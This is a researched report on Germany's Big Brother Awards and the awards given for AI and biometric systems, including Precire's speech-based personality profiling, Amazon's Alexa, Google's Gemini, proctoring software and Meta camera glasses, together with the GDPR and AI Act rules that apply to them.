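# The German Big Brother Awards for algorithmic, AI and biometric systems

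## What the awards are and how the jury chooses

The Big Brother Awards are negative prizes for harm to privacy. In Germany, a jury presents them about once a year to companies, authorities, organisations and individuals. Digitalcourage, a digital-rights association in Bielefeld, runs the event. According to its page *What are the BigBrotherAwards?*, an awardee has invaded people's privacy in a prominent and sustained way, sold personal data, or used data for something other than its original purpose.

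The awards are named after the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Rena Tangens, who helped start the German awards, called the metaphor problematic in an interview that Cornelia Sollfrank published as *Nobody wants that honour* (2001). She said it makes people think of an all-powerful police state, while the jury also worries about companies, whose methods are often subtler.

Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International launched the awards in Britain in 1998. Austria followed in 1999, and Germany and Switzerland in 2000. Groups in 19 countries have held them at least sporadically, according to Rolf Gössner's *Datenkraken im Öffentlichen Dienst* (2021), a collection of his speeches from two decades on the German jury. The journalist Detlef Borchers notes in *Data protection over the long haul*, his history of the prize's first 25 years, that the awards ended long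 ago outside Germany. The German ceremony, in Bielefeld, has grown from an event in a small cellar to a gala with music.

Digitalcourage dates from 1987. Until 2012 it was called FoeBuD, short for a deliberately clumsy German phrase about promoting "public mobile and immobile data traffic". *Die BigBrotherAwards*, an early FoeBuD information sheet, records that FoeBuD held the first German ceremony in October 2000 with the Chaos Computer Club (a hackers' association), the German Association for Data Protection (DVD) and FITUG, a society for information technology. Digitalcourage's *Transparenzbericht* reports income of 1.3 million euros for 2023, about 85 per cent of it from membership fees and donations, with no company or single large donor giving more than a tenth.

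### From tip to gala

Anyone can propose an awardee. The online form in Digitalcourage's *Nominate* requires only the nominee and the reasons. People may stay anonymous, but the jury then cannot ask them follow-up questions. Gössner writes that more than a hundred proposals usually arrive, and that quite a few come from insiders who want to expose their own organisation's practices. In *BigBrotherAwards Deutschland*, a notice for a hacker gathering, Digitalcourage asks for insider knowledge and "incriminating logs".

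The jury then meets and chooses the winners. Andrea Jonjic-Beitter reported in *Nominierungen für die Big Brother Awards 2013 sind bis zum 31. Dezember* that nominations for the 2013 round closed at the end of December and the gala followed in April. The gala has recently moved to the autumn. Each juror researches a case and later presents it.

The criteria are loose. Tangens told Sollfrank that the jury did not want to restrict itself to provable abuse and also looked for new dangers created by a technology. The jury asks how widespread a practice is and how easily an audience can grasp it. The second test is unrelated to the damage a practice does, and it favours a talking loudspeaker over an obscure database. Categories are also adapted to fit cases. Digitalcourage's *BigBrotherAwards 2021* (2021) introduced one called "What makes me really angry" for Google, and in 2026 Deutsche Telekom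 received a "preventive" award for a merger it was still planning. Some nominees that do not win receive a public reprimand.

In at least some years, awardees learn of the prize before the ceremony. In 2017 the IT industry association Bitkom had prepared a video message instead of sending a guest, according to Digitalcourage's *BigBrotherAwards 2017* (2017). Shortly before that ceremony the artist padeluun, a juror who uses only that name, telephoned Prudsys, a maker of pricing software. By his account in Digitalcourage's *Prudsys will Preisdiskriminierung „ausdiskutieren“* (2017), the company's representative told him that society still had to discuss the ethics of such software. Prudsys then held its own event and did not invite the organisers. Nothing in padeluun's account suggests that the call could have changed the verdict.

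At the gala, usually before 400 people or more and a larger audience online, a juror gives a laudation for each awardee. A laudation is normally a speech in praise of a prizewinner, but here the term is ironic and the speech sets out the accusations. The trophy is a figure cut in two by a pane of glass, which bears a passage from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in hexadecimal code. Afterwards the audience votes for the award that shocked it most. Digitalcourage's *"Historical amnesia" shocks the most* reports that in 2020 a plan for a lifelong personal identification number beat headbands for measuring schoolchildren's concentration.

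### What awardees do about it

Most winners stay away from the ceremony. Gössner quotes Tangens on their three usual responses: ignore, deny, play down. Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom are among the companies that did attend, and Digitalcourage's *Time for Change* (2016) records that the petition platform change.org collected its prize in 2016. By Gössner's account, no minister or head of a security authority came to face the jury in twenty years. Interior ministers are nevertheless the most frequent winners. Borchers counts Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister who received an award in 2025, as the fourteenth.

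The 2012 round was typical, though it had little to do with AI. Its awardees included the makers of FinFisher, a program that lets authorities break into computers, the water-filter company Brita, and the frozen-food deliverer Bofrost. None of the recipients were in the hall, according to DW's *Big Brother Awards* (2012). "Sometimes they have a backbone, but it's seldom," padeluun said of companies that accept.

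Other winners reply in writing. After the 2018 gala, Microsoft sent an e-mail and Amazon put out a statement, which the organisers called wrong on several points. Digitalcourage's *Curtains up for the BigBrotherAwards* (2018) lists both among its later updates, along with a report that Soma Analytics, which makes a stress app for employees, had moved away from analysing voices. *Artikel mit Schlagwort 'BigBrotherAwards'*, a German news site's collection of reports on the prize, includes Digitalcourage's allegation in June 2021 that one of that year's winners was putting pressure on journalists over their coverage. The same company reportedly promised to become more privacy-friendly, but the organisers dismissed the promise.

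Digitalcourage collects press reports and publishes updates on some awardees, mostly in German. It also claims that some awards had results, but these claims need careful reading. In September 2020 the jury gave an award to the clothing chain H&M, whose team leaders in Nuremberg had questioned staff in seemingly private chats and filed the answers. Two weeks later, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the company 35.3 million euros, as Digitalcourage's *35 Millionen Euro Bußgeld für H&M* (2020) reports. A regulator could not build such a case in two weeks, so the fine shows that the jury had picked a serious offender but is little evidence that the award had any influence. The organisers have a better claim in Baden-Württemberg, where the education minister wanted Microsoft 365 on the state's school platform. Digitalcourage's *Success Story* credits the 2020 award with setting off the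 criticism that ended the plan, though this is also the organiser's own interpretation.

### The jury, and what a laudation is worth

Four people formed the core of the 2026 jury, by the list that Digitalcourage published:

- Elisabeth Niekrenz, a data protection lawyer at the firm Spirit Legal in Leipzig and a member of the association Digitale Gesellschaft
- Thilo Weichert, a former data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, for the DVD and the expert group Netzwerk Datenschutzexpertise
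- Frank Rosengart, a software developer and juror since 2002, for the Chaos Computer Club
- Rena Tangens, for Digitalcourage

The jury's two guests were Ralf Bendrath, who advises the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, and Teckids, a community of children, teenagers and adults who explore technology together. Weichert also co-chairs Digitalcourage and Tangens is its political director, so half of the core jury holds a senior post with the organiser. Nobody on the list represents the police or the technology industry. The panel was somewhat broader in 2019. Digitalcourage's *BigBrotherAwards 2019* (2019) lists six jurors, including Gössner for the International League for Human Rights and Peter Wedde, a professor in Frankfurt.

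A laudation is closer to a prosecutor's speech than to an audit. The juror who researched the case also argues it, no one presents the awardee's side, and the jury has no points scale to separate awardees from near misses. In the speech for Amazon's voice assistant, padeluun (2018), in *Consumer Protection (2018)*, said the jury could largely have honoured Apple's, Google's, Microsoft's and Samsung's assistants at the same time. A company's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it behaved well.

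Some of the evidence in these speeches is still very good. In 2025 Rosengart quoted Google's own privacy notice, which anyone can check. In it, Google tells users of its assistant Gemini not to enter anything confidential that they would not want human reviewers to see. Forecasts of what a company or a state might do with its data are harder to test, and the jury's criteria encourage such forecasts.

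Sollfrank asked in 2001 whether all the awardees had broken the law, given that Germany already had a fairly good data protection law. Tangens said they had not necessarily done so. Enforcement is the job of the data protection officials, and the jury may well pick a practice that keeps to the letter of the law, partly to show where the law needs to change. An award is therefore not a finding of illegality. Prudsys complained in its telephone call that the jury was passing judgment before society had held the debate. The organisers replied that the company had missed its chances to hold it with them. Basic Thinking (2018), a German technology site, was also guarded in its coverage, writing of "alleged" abuses and observing that not every awardee was happy with the decision.

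Tangens also insisted that the award "is not about denouncing" and that it aims to bring about change. The tone of the galas makes this hard to accept entirely. Digitalcourage's *BigBrotherAwards 2026* (2026) speaks of "data rogues" and describes two optician chains as dealers in "stalker glasses". Mockery gets the organisers the headlines they want, but it gives awardees little reason to come and talk.

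### Two legal ideas behind the speeches

Most laudations rely on informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established this right on 15 December 1983, in a judgment on the national census. In the central passage, which FoeBuD's information sheet reprints, the court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. If they suspect that someone is permanently recording unusual behaviour, they will try not to stand out. This also harms democracy, which needs citizens who are able to act and take part.

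A woman thinking of joining a residents' group against a new bypass, for example, may stay at home if she expects the town hall to note who attends and fears trouble from it. On the court's view, she and the town have both lost something, even though nobody has misused her data. This explains why the jury feels able to condemn a system without identifying a victim. The argument rests on a prediction about how people behave under observation, which the passage supports with reasoning but no measurements.

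Purpose limitation is the narrower rule that personal data may generally be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. It is now part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Tangens's example in 2001 was the loyalty card Payback, which then had 12 million members and partners from supermarkets to cinemas. The operator has to know what a customer spent to credit points, but merging purchases from all the partners into one advertising profile is a different purpose. Payback obtained permission for this with an extra signature on the application form. Tangens said that customers who signed released the company from data protection law. That is too strong, since the law itself allows data use based on consent, but few people at a supermarket till will have pictured the profile they were agreeing to. Purpose limitation is also at issue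 whenever software searches across data that different offices or shops used to store separately.

### The awards that concern AI

This report covers only the prizes whose stated reason depends on a system that infers, scores, identifies, recommends or answers, whether or not its maker calls it AI. IBM's Social Dashboard qualifies because, according to Digitalcourage (2016), it calculated a score for each employee from contacts on the company's internal network. Change.org qualifies because, according to the jury's reasons, published by Digitalcourage (2016), it built profiles of political opinion from petition signatures. The insurer Generali's points scheme, summarised by EDRi (2016), a European network of digital-rights groups, is behavioural scoring because it turns records of what customers do into a rating that affects their treatment. FIfF (2018), an association of computer scientists,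 reported the case against Soma Analytics. Digitalcourage's *Winners* supplies the charges against Google and TikTok. All the charges in the table are the jury's.

| Year | Awardee | System | Charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IBM Germany | Social Dashboard | Scores employees' "social reputation" | Digitalcourage |
| 2016 | change.org | Profiles of petition signers | Exploits political opinions for profit | Digitalcourage |
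| 2016 | Generali | Points for healthy behaviour | Trains customers and erodes solidarity in insurance | EDRi |
| 2017 | Prudsys | Pricing software | Sets prices by what it finds out about the customer | Digitalcourage |
| 2018 | Amazon | Alexa voice assistant | Keeps recordings from the home for months | padeluun |
| 2018 | Soma Analytics | Kelaa stress app | Evaluates employees' health data for employers | FIfF |
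| 2019 | Precire Technologies | Speech analysis | Helps to preselect job applicants | Digitalcourage |
| 2019 | Peter Beuth, interior minister of Hesse | Palantir analysis software | Bought and used it for the police | Digitalcourage |
| 2020 | BrainCo and Leibniz Science Campus Tübingen | EEG headbands | Developed them to monitor pupils' concentration | Digitalcourage |
| 2021 | Proctorio | AI-based exam supervision | Seeks total control of students in online exams | Digitalcourage |
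| 2025 | Alexander Dobrindt | Face search online; Palantir software under review | Plans a "security package" of surveillance | Borchers |
| 2025 | Google | Gemini on Android phones | Installs it covertly and compulsorily | Digitalcourage |
| 2025 | TikTok | Recommendation feed | Manipulates political convictions and values | Digitalcourage |
| 2025 | Hanover Administrative Court and Federal Labour Court | Amazon's performance measurement and personnel software | Ruled in Amazon's favour | Borchers |
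| 2026 | Apollo Optik and Fielmann | Ray-Ban/Meta camera glasses | Sell "stalker glasses" | Digitalcourage |

That makes fifteen prizes, about one in ten of the "roughly 150 awardees" that Digitalcourage counts since 2000. The number is a minimum. Quartz's *Barbie & NSA win big in "Big Brother" awards for privacy abuses* (2015) reported a technology prize for Hello Barbie, a "smart" version of the doll, and a stricter or looser reading of the test would shift a few cases. Tesla is the closest call. It received an award in 2020 because its cars constantly watch their passengers and surroundings, according to Digitalcourage's *Rescheduled, but still remembered* (2020). That charge is more about recording people than drawing conclusions from the pictures.

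## Software that rates applicants, employees, students and customers

Precire Technologies, a company in Aachen, offered software that turned 15 minutes of small talk into a personality profile. The jury gave the company the 2019 award in the "Communication" category for its "scientifically dubious, probably illegal, and dangerous" speech analysis. The English version of the laudation, by Tangens (2019), in *Communication*, wrongly dates the award to 2018 in its opening sentence. Lisken (2019), in *German Big Brother Awards*, reported that the gala took place on 8 June 2019, and the German text in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019) has the right year.

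### From a phone call to a personality profile

The applicant answers a computer's questions by telephone, describing a typical Sunday, their last holiday and what they enjoy most at work. The employer has no interest in the answers and uses the questions only to keep the applicant talking for about 15 minutes, so that the software has a speech sample.

The company says the software breaks this sample into more than 500,000 components, a claim Tangens reports with some scepticism. The components cover both sound and wording, including pitch, volume, speed, rhythm, the length of pauses and sentences, the number of filler words, and how often the speaker says "I" or the impersonal "one".

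The software then compares the applicant with people in Precire's database, which held speech samples and psychological test results from thousands of people. It finds those who speak like the applicant and assigns their test results to her. If fast talkers in the database tended to score high on curiosity, a fast-talking applicant gets a high curiosity rating, whether or not she is curious. When the journalist Eva Wolfangel tried the system on herself, it rated her as extremely curious (8 out of 9), agreeable (8), sociable (7) and fairly willing to take risks (6). It also rated her as reserved in her communication and "not very supportive".

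Employers used such profiles to preselect applicants. More than 100 companies in Germany were reportedly customers, including the recruitment agency Randstad, the consultancy KPMG, Vodafone and the health insurer DAK. Precire also sold a coaching app for people who wanted to speak better, and a service for call centres that apparently analyses the caller's speech during the conversation and suggests to the agent what to say or offer next.

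### Scientifically dubious

Precire claimed on its website that numerous internal and external studies had validated its method, and it pointed to a book from the academic publisher Springer Gabler. Uwe Kanning, a professor of business psychology in Osnabrück, reviewed the book. According to Tangens, he objected that there was no independent research, that the algorithm was a trade secret, and that the available studies were master's theses using data from Precire. The company refused to publish more. Bärbel Schwertfeger, who investigated Precire for the trade journal *Personalmagazin* in 2015, wrote that the company had asked one interested scientist to sign a gagging contract, and that she herself received a lawyer's warning letter before her article appeared.

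Outsiders could not find out whether the ratings were wrong, which is bad enough for a test that helps decide who gets a job. The method also works only if speech predicts personality and personality predicts performance at work. Tangens found no evidence that the software could predict how applicants would later perform.

Her best argument is that Precire dismissed ordinary psychological tests because people can guess the desired answers, yet trained its own system on the results of such tests. If the people in the database flattered themselves, the software reproduces that bias. Precire also likened speech to unchangeable DNA but sold an app for changing how people speak, so applicants could presumably practise for its assessment too.

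Two of the laudation's comparisons are weaker. Tangens compares Precire's correlations to choosing managers by shoe size, but a correlation can be useful without a known cause, provided it holds for new people. She also compares the profiles to horoscopes, which are vague enough to fit anyone (psychologists call this the Barnum effect). That comparison fits a phrase like "reserved style of communicating", but not a score of 8 out of 9, which is specific enough to be wrong.

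In a later independent study of similar systems, *Automated video interview personality assessments* (2022), Louis Hickman and colleagues built models that rated personality from the words, voices and facial behaviour of about 1,000 people in mock interviews. Models trained on interviewers' impressions had some validity, though the evidence on their reliability was mixed. Models trained on people's descriptions of themselves had little validity or reliability. This second result counts against Precire's approach if its psychological tests were the usual self-report questionnaires, although Hickman's team did not test Precire.

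### Probably illegal

Taking part in the job interviews is voluntary, but Tangens asks how freely anyone consents when a very desirable job is at stake. Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires anyone assessing whether an employee or applicant consented freely to consider how much that person depended on the employer. An applicant is in a much better position if they can ask for a human interviewer without any disadvantage.

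She says that using the software in call centres "is illegal", citing the confidentiality of telecommunications and section 201 of the Criminal Code, which makes it a crime to record someone's private words without authority. Whether the use is legal therefore depends largely on what callers have agreed to. Someone who hears that the company records calls "for quality improvement" and stays on the line has arguably accepted a recording, but hardly a psychological assessment. A breach of purpose limitation looks easier to show than a crime. Precire's co-founder Dirk Gratzel gave "Is this health-insured person depressed?" as an example of a question customers might want answered. The legal requirements for that are stricter still, because the GDPR gives health data special protection.

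Tangens wanted the data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia to start a criminal case. Eighteen months later, BigBrotherAwards' *Updates* still called the method probably unlawful, which suggests that no court had settled the question.

### Dangerous

Precire's managers presented the software as a remedy for prejudice. Thomas Belker, who became chief executive in May 2019, had been on the board of the insurer Talanx, a Precire customer. He argued that the software had none of a human recruiter's unconscious prejudice and ignored sex and skin colour.

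Tangens replied that the choice of reference group decides what counts as good. For a product that assessed managers, Precire used YouTube speeches by board members of the 30 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. Those boards were overwhelmingly male, and the software measures pitch, so it could rate women lower without any record of their sex. Tangens points to an advertising clip in which a man in a grey suit and red tie welcomes a new colleague dressed the same way, but a comparison of men's and women's ratings would be better evidence of whether the software did this. Kanning wrote that the study's strength lay in its entertainment value. Prepared speeches are also an odd standard for judging a chat about Sundays.

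For call centres, by contrast, Tangens's worry is that the software might work. She concedes that speech analysis may well pick up a caller's dialect, insecurity or stress. A company that can tell whether an angry customer really wants to leave or only wants a discount can bargain accordingly, without the customer knowing. Peter Wedde, another juror, added at the same gala that some call centres used such software to check whether callers were lying, or to monitor their own staff by voice, as Stefan Hügel (2019) reported in *FIfF-Kommunikation*.

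Tangens ended with a demand for a legal ban on using speech analysis and AI to assess personality, emotions and motivations.

### Precire's reply and what became of the product

Zeit Online, a news site, was the only 2019 awardee to send a representative to the gala. On the same day, BigBrotherAwards published a note on Precire's reaction and claimed in the headline that the company had confirmed the complaints by playing them down. Precire's fullest defence came before the award, when Gratzel told *Der Spiegel* that a machine made far fewer errors than a recruiter and could only be objective.

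Sebastian Saxe, a board member of the Hamburg Port Authority, objected that preselection by software would keep out people with rough edges who later turn out to fit in well.

Customers were still using the speech analysis in December 2020, after the award. In March 2021, BigBrotherAwards reported that the 4 Technology Group, an alliance of communications and AI companies, had bought the firm.

### Scores for colleagues, policyholders and pupils

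IBM appears on Tangens's list of Precire customers, and its German branch had won an award in 2016 for the Social Dashboard, which scored employees by their contacts on the internal network. A score like this favours people who are visible online over, for example, an engineer who helps colleagues in person all day, because the network records little of that help.

Generali, which also received an award in 2016, rates its customers. They send the insurer data on healthy behaviour, such as exercise and check-ups, and receive points and bonuses in return. Healthy and sick people share a risk through insurance, so each discount for the fit leaves more of the cost to everyone else, which explains the jury's concern about solidarity. The consumer association Bund der Versicherten took Generali to court over the scheme and won in early 2021. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice also found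 clauses in the scheme's disability insurance invalid. One of them allowed the insurer to treat customers as if they had not lived healthily whenever their data did not arrive, whatever the reason. The judges objected to unfair contract terms but did not forbid insurers to reward behaviour.

In 2018 the jury accused Soma Analytics, whose Kelaa app monitored various measurements to estimate how healthy a user was, of evaluating employees' health data for employers. Johann Huber, the managing director, replied that the jury's reasons were outdated and factually wrong, and that a simple enquiry would have cleared up the misunderstanding. Jürgen Frömmrich, a Green politician in Hesse whose parliamentary group had won an award that year, also complained, saying that nobody had told him in advance. Basic Thinking took these complaints seriously and advised the organisers to study their targets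 more closely.

That is fair advice, since a phone call takes little effort. The jury had firmer evidence a year later, when it reprimanded apps that track users' moods. One of them, Moodpath, helps people judge whether they may be depressed. An analysis had found that it sent users' IP addresses and advertising IDs to Facebook.

The 2020 award for BrainCo and the Leibniz Science Campus Tübingen concerned children. BrainCo's headband records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head (EEG), and software converts the signals into a concentration level. A primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, tried the headbands in 2019. A coloured light on each band showed how attentive the child supposedly was, and the teacher received the readings on a computer. The trial stopped after a public outcry. Even an accurate reading could not show whether a child was concentrating on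 the lesson or on something else.

Proctorio, which received an award in 2021, supervises online exams through the student's own webcam, microphone and browser. Its software flags unusual behaviour, such as looking away from the screen, for a teacher to review. The jury accused the company of seeking total control over students. Proctorio's standard defence is that the teacher decides whether anyone has cheated.

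Such software can also fail earlier, when it tries to detect a face. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had to shine a lamp on her face because the software kept failing to detect it. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that she had presented enough evidence to presume discrimination. In October 2023, it concluded that the university had rebutted that presumption, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

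### An award for two courts

In October 2025 the jury gave its Workplace award to two courts for what Digitalcourage calls "drastic miscarriages of justice" in cases about Amazon. One of them, the Hanover Administrative Court, had ruled on the company's logistics centre in Winsen, south of Hamburg, where Amazon continuously measures the performance of "pickers", the workers who fetch goods from the shelves.

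The employees' works council complained to Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner in 2017. The commissioner found that Amazon seriously interfered with the workers' informational self-determination. The dispute reached the court, which held a hearing on Amazon's premises and ruled for the company on 9 February 2023. According to Borchers, the judges reasoned that the measurements made objective feedback possible, and that storing the data permanently was necessary for training the employees and therefore in the employees' interest.

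The next day, in LfD Niedersachsen's press release *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), Barbara Thiel, the commissioner at the time, still insisted that the workers' personality rights outweighed the company's interests. Her office then appealed, according to Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*.

Precire's managers had also called their ratings objective. Amazon is more justified in using the word, since counting parcels is far more reliable than inferring character from pauses in speech. But the commissioner's objection would hold even if every count were correct, because the pressure comes from constant observation. Still, "miscarriage of justice" is a harsh description of a reasoned judgment that was open to appeal.

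The Federal Labour Court shared the award for a case about personnel software that processes Amazon employees' data in the United States. A works council wanted a say in the software's introduction. The court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible and gave hardly any reasons.

Few such disputes become public. In 2019 the jury gave no Workplace award, and Wedde used the slot to explain why. He said journalists find individual complaints too small, while companies' internal reporting channels keep the big cases from getting out. Only about a third of companies have a works council. One of his examples was an employer that checked sales staff's results against the salary database and dismissed those who seemed too expensive for what they sold.

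### What the law now forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR is the EU's general rule on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

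On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for companies that only supply ratings to argue that somebody else makes the decision. A woman had been refused a loan after Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplied a poor score. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

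The case was about credit, but its reasoning applies fairly well to hiring. The firm that produced a rating may well come under Article 22 if an employer rejects everyone below a certain score, but probably not if a recruiter reads the profile as one item among several.

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers emotions and intentions that a system derives from biometric data, such as the voice or the face. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it protects job applicants as well as employees. It prohibits a call centre from using AI to track anger in its agents' voices, but not in its customers' voices.

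The ban covers some of the awardees' products but not others. A school that used headbands to monitor attention would probably break it, since the guidelines treat inferring students' attention as forbidden. The ban does not cover software that tracks a student's eyes to detect cheating, as long as the software does not infer emotions. It is less clear whether the ban covers Precire's personality ratings, because curiosity and agreeableness are traits, not emotions. Tangens had asked for a ban on assessing all of these in every setting. The Act instead provides for duties such as human oversight and record-keeping for AI used in hiring, monitoring workers' performance and supervising exams.

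No known source links an award to the judgment or the ban, and the organisers don't always claim credit for such changes. They list news about Schufa as updates to a 2001 award, and in March 2021 they reported that the agency had partly withdrawn a plan to look through people's bank statements. They attributed this to massive public criticism and did not mention the prize as a cause.

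## Voice assistants, camera glasses and other consumer AI

Consumers choose to buy voice assistants and camera glasses, whereas employers and universities impose the rating systems described above on their employees and students. The jury still has grounds to object to these consumer products, because they also pick up people who neither bought them nor agreed to their use, such as a visitor in the kitchen or a woman at the next table in a café.

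### From the wake word to the cloud

Hello Barbie, the talking doll that won the Technology award in 2015, had a microphone, a loudspeaker and Wi-Fi. When a child pressed a button and spoke, the doll sent the recording to the servers of ToyTalk, a US company specialising in children's speech. According to the award speech, BigBrotherAwards' *Hello Barbie* (2015), the system remembered what a child had said so that the doll could bring it up later. Parents could get a daily or weekly e-mail with a record of the conversations. Intellectual Property Watch's *German Big Brother Awards To German Secret Service, Interior Minister, And Barbie* reports that Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, who presented the award, said Orwell had not expected people to pay for their telescreens voluntarily.

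The Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood, a US group, had already demanded that Mattel, the manufacturer, stop production. In its press release, *Child Advocates Mobilize to Stop Mattel’s Eavesdropping “Hello Barbie”* (2015), it objected that the microphone also picked up other conversations nearby. According to Fortune (2015), Mattel said in its defence that the doll listened only when someone activated the speech recognition, that parents had to consent, and that nobody could use the data to advertise to the child. The e-mails are harder to defend because they reassure parents by letting them read what a child thought she had told a friend. Mattel did not sell the doll in Europe because it expected privacy concerns there, so it was not available in Germany when the jury condemned it.

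Amazon's Alexa, which won in 2018, can be activated without pressing a button. Its microphone is always on, and a program on the device compares the sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon says in its published answers to customers, quoted in Sharma (2019), that the device stores and sends no audio until it detects that word or someone activates it by hand. The device then records the next sentences and sends them to Amazon's servers, where software turns the speech into text, interprets the request and carries it out, for example by setting a timer or ordering a product.

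The jury objected to the recordings staying on the servers, not to this step, which was already well known. In his laudation *Amazon Alexa*, padeluun (2018) explained that whoever installs the device can open an app, see every captured fragment with its date and time, and play it back months later. He recommended that counsellors for stalking victims keep this in mind. As a precaution when entering someone's home, he called out an order for a hundred cans of ravioli to see whether the hosts looked nervous. According to a press review by the Internationale Liga für Menschenrechte (2018), he also said that nobody knew how long Amazon kept the files or who had access to them.

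In April 2019, journalists revealed that Amazon employed people in several countries to listen to recordings and annotate them to improve the software's speech recognition. According to Sharma, Amazon responded that it handled the information sensitively and removed anything that identified a person. Removing identifying details from recordings is difficult, since people say names aloud and a voice is itself recognisable. Amazon later added a setting that keeps a customer's recordings away from human reviewers.

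A man in Germany who had no Alexa device asked Amazon for a copy of his data, as the GDPR allows. Two months later he received 1,700 recordings of a stranger, according to MIT Technology Review's *A man asked for his data from Amazon* (2018). Amazon did not answer his questions, so he gave the files to the computer magazine c't. Its reporter identified the speaker from names and local weather forecasts in the recordings. Amazon had not told the speaker about the leak. The company blamed human error, but the error could do this much damage only because Amazon still had the recordings.

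Stored voice recordings can also be put to new uses. In December 2020, a court in Regensburg became the first in Germany to admit Alexa recordings as evidence, and Amazon voluntarily handed over two files from the night of the crime, as BigBrotherAwards' *Alexa-Aufnahmen als Beweismittel zugelassen* (2020) notes. Customers do not talk to a smart speaker to create evidence, though many people will welcome this use in a serious criminal case. In the United States, Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay 25 million dollars over accusations that it had kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests.

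The popular suspicion that Alexa secretly records everything is less well supported. A technician who examined the device for the weekly *Die Zeit* could not rule it out, because the data leave the house encrypted. But encryption does not hide the amount of data, so a constant stream of sound would be hard to hide from anyone measuring the traffic. padeluun himself guessed that Amazon would not take the risk. Accidental recording is a more realistic worry. In *Hey Alexa, Come Clean About How Much You’re Really Recording Us*, Fowler (2018) described voice assistants as far from perfect at responding only when people want them to.

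Much of the laudation is about the future. padeluun had looked through patents held by Amazon, Google and others for recognising a speaker's mood, telling voices apart and searching all speech in a room for keywords that could trigger advertising. He expected the companies to say they had patented these ideas in passing and would never use them, an answer he had heard for thirty years. A patent shows that a company wants to own an idea, but it is poor evidence that the company plans to use it. padeluun's prediction that Alexa would "soon" stop waiting for its wake word has not come true in the form he described. But Alexa can tell household members apart by voice, and in March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some American owners keep their recordings from going to the cloud.

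### Gemini on Android phones

A phone assistant can access more than speech. In 2025 Google received the Technology award for Gemini, the AI assistant that is replacing the older Google Assistant on Android phones. Rosengart explained in *Google* that most phones install app updates automatically, so an owner's assistant may change overnight.

The old assistant started apps and read out the weather. Gemini can also connect to chats, read messages and draft replies. It handles simple tasks on the phone but sends most requests to Google's servers. Some conversations go to human reviewers, who read and annotate them for training, and Google may keep this material for up to three years. Rosengart cited a *Guardian* report that people who do such work for Google's contractors are underpaid, are under great time pressure and sometimes have to classify violent or sexually explicit material.

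Users can limit all this, but the controls are in several menus:

- They can turn off activity tracking and object to the use of their conversations for training.
- They can cut Gemini's connections to individual apps.
- They can use a private mode, which keeps a conversation out of training, although Google still stores it for 72 hours.
- They can deactivate Gemini altogether.

Google made the first of these controls more confusing in the summer of 2025. It told users by e-mail that, from 7 July, Gemini would be able to help with phone calls, text messages and WhatsApp whether the activity setting was on or off. Google said it does not review conversations or train on them while the setting is off. By that account, privacy-minded users could now dictate a text message without contributing training data. But users who had switched the setting off to keep Gemini out of their messages could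 take the e-mail to mean that this would no longer work.

The jury calls the installation "compulsory", but "on by default" would be more accurate because people can deactivate the software. However, Google has announced that it will withdraw the old, simpler assistant from most phones, so people who liked it won't be able to keep it there. Defaults also have a large effect when changing them means going through submenus. Consent is a more serious problem. A user who lets Gemini read a chat also exposes everything the other person wrote in it, and no setting on the user's phone can obtain that person's consent.

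Rosengart also feared that parts of a private message, such as a password, could appear in an answer to another user. Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text word for word, and researchers have extracted some with targeted prompts. Rosengart admitted that an accidental leak was improbable. Google says it detects such data and excludes it from training.

Google's general defence is its security. In a post on its security blog, Google (2024) called Gemini a "trusted assistant" and promised "end-to-end protection" through its own infrastructure. This addresses the risk of hackers, but the Big Brother Awards jury is worried about Google itself. In September 2025 a US court jury ordered Google to pay 425 million dollars for continuing to collect data from about 98 million users who had switched off a tracking function. BigBrotherAwards' *425 Millionen Dollar Strafe für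 Google!* (2025) lists the verdict as an update to Google's earlier awards. The case did not concern Gemini, but it is a good reason to ask what Google's settings do when users switch them off.

### Camera glasses at the optician's

An Alexa owner can at least warn visitors, but people who pass someone wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the street may not notice the camera, because the glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans. The frame also holds microphones and small loudspeakers. Wearers take photos or videos by pressing a button or speaking a command, and the recordings go to their phone. They can also ask Meta's AI assistant about whatever is in front of them, and the glasses then send an image to Meta's servers.

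A small light on the front of the frame is supposed to warn bystanders that the glasses are recording. It works only if they look at the glasses, notice the light in daylight and know what it means. Meta designed the glasses not to record when the light is covered, but tinkerers have found ways to disable the light.

The jury gave its 2026 Technology award to Fielmann and Apollo Optik, two German chains that sell camera glasses. In her laudation, Elisabeth Niekrenz called the product "disguised stalkerware" (Bergt, 2026, *Big Brother Award wegen Smart Glasses*). Stalkerware normally means software that someone hides on another person's phone to spy on them. The word fits what some wearers do with the glasses better than the product itself, which has plenty of innocent uses.

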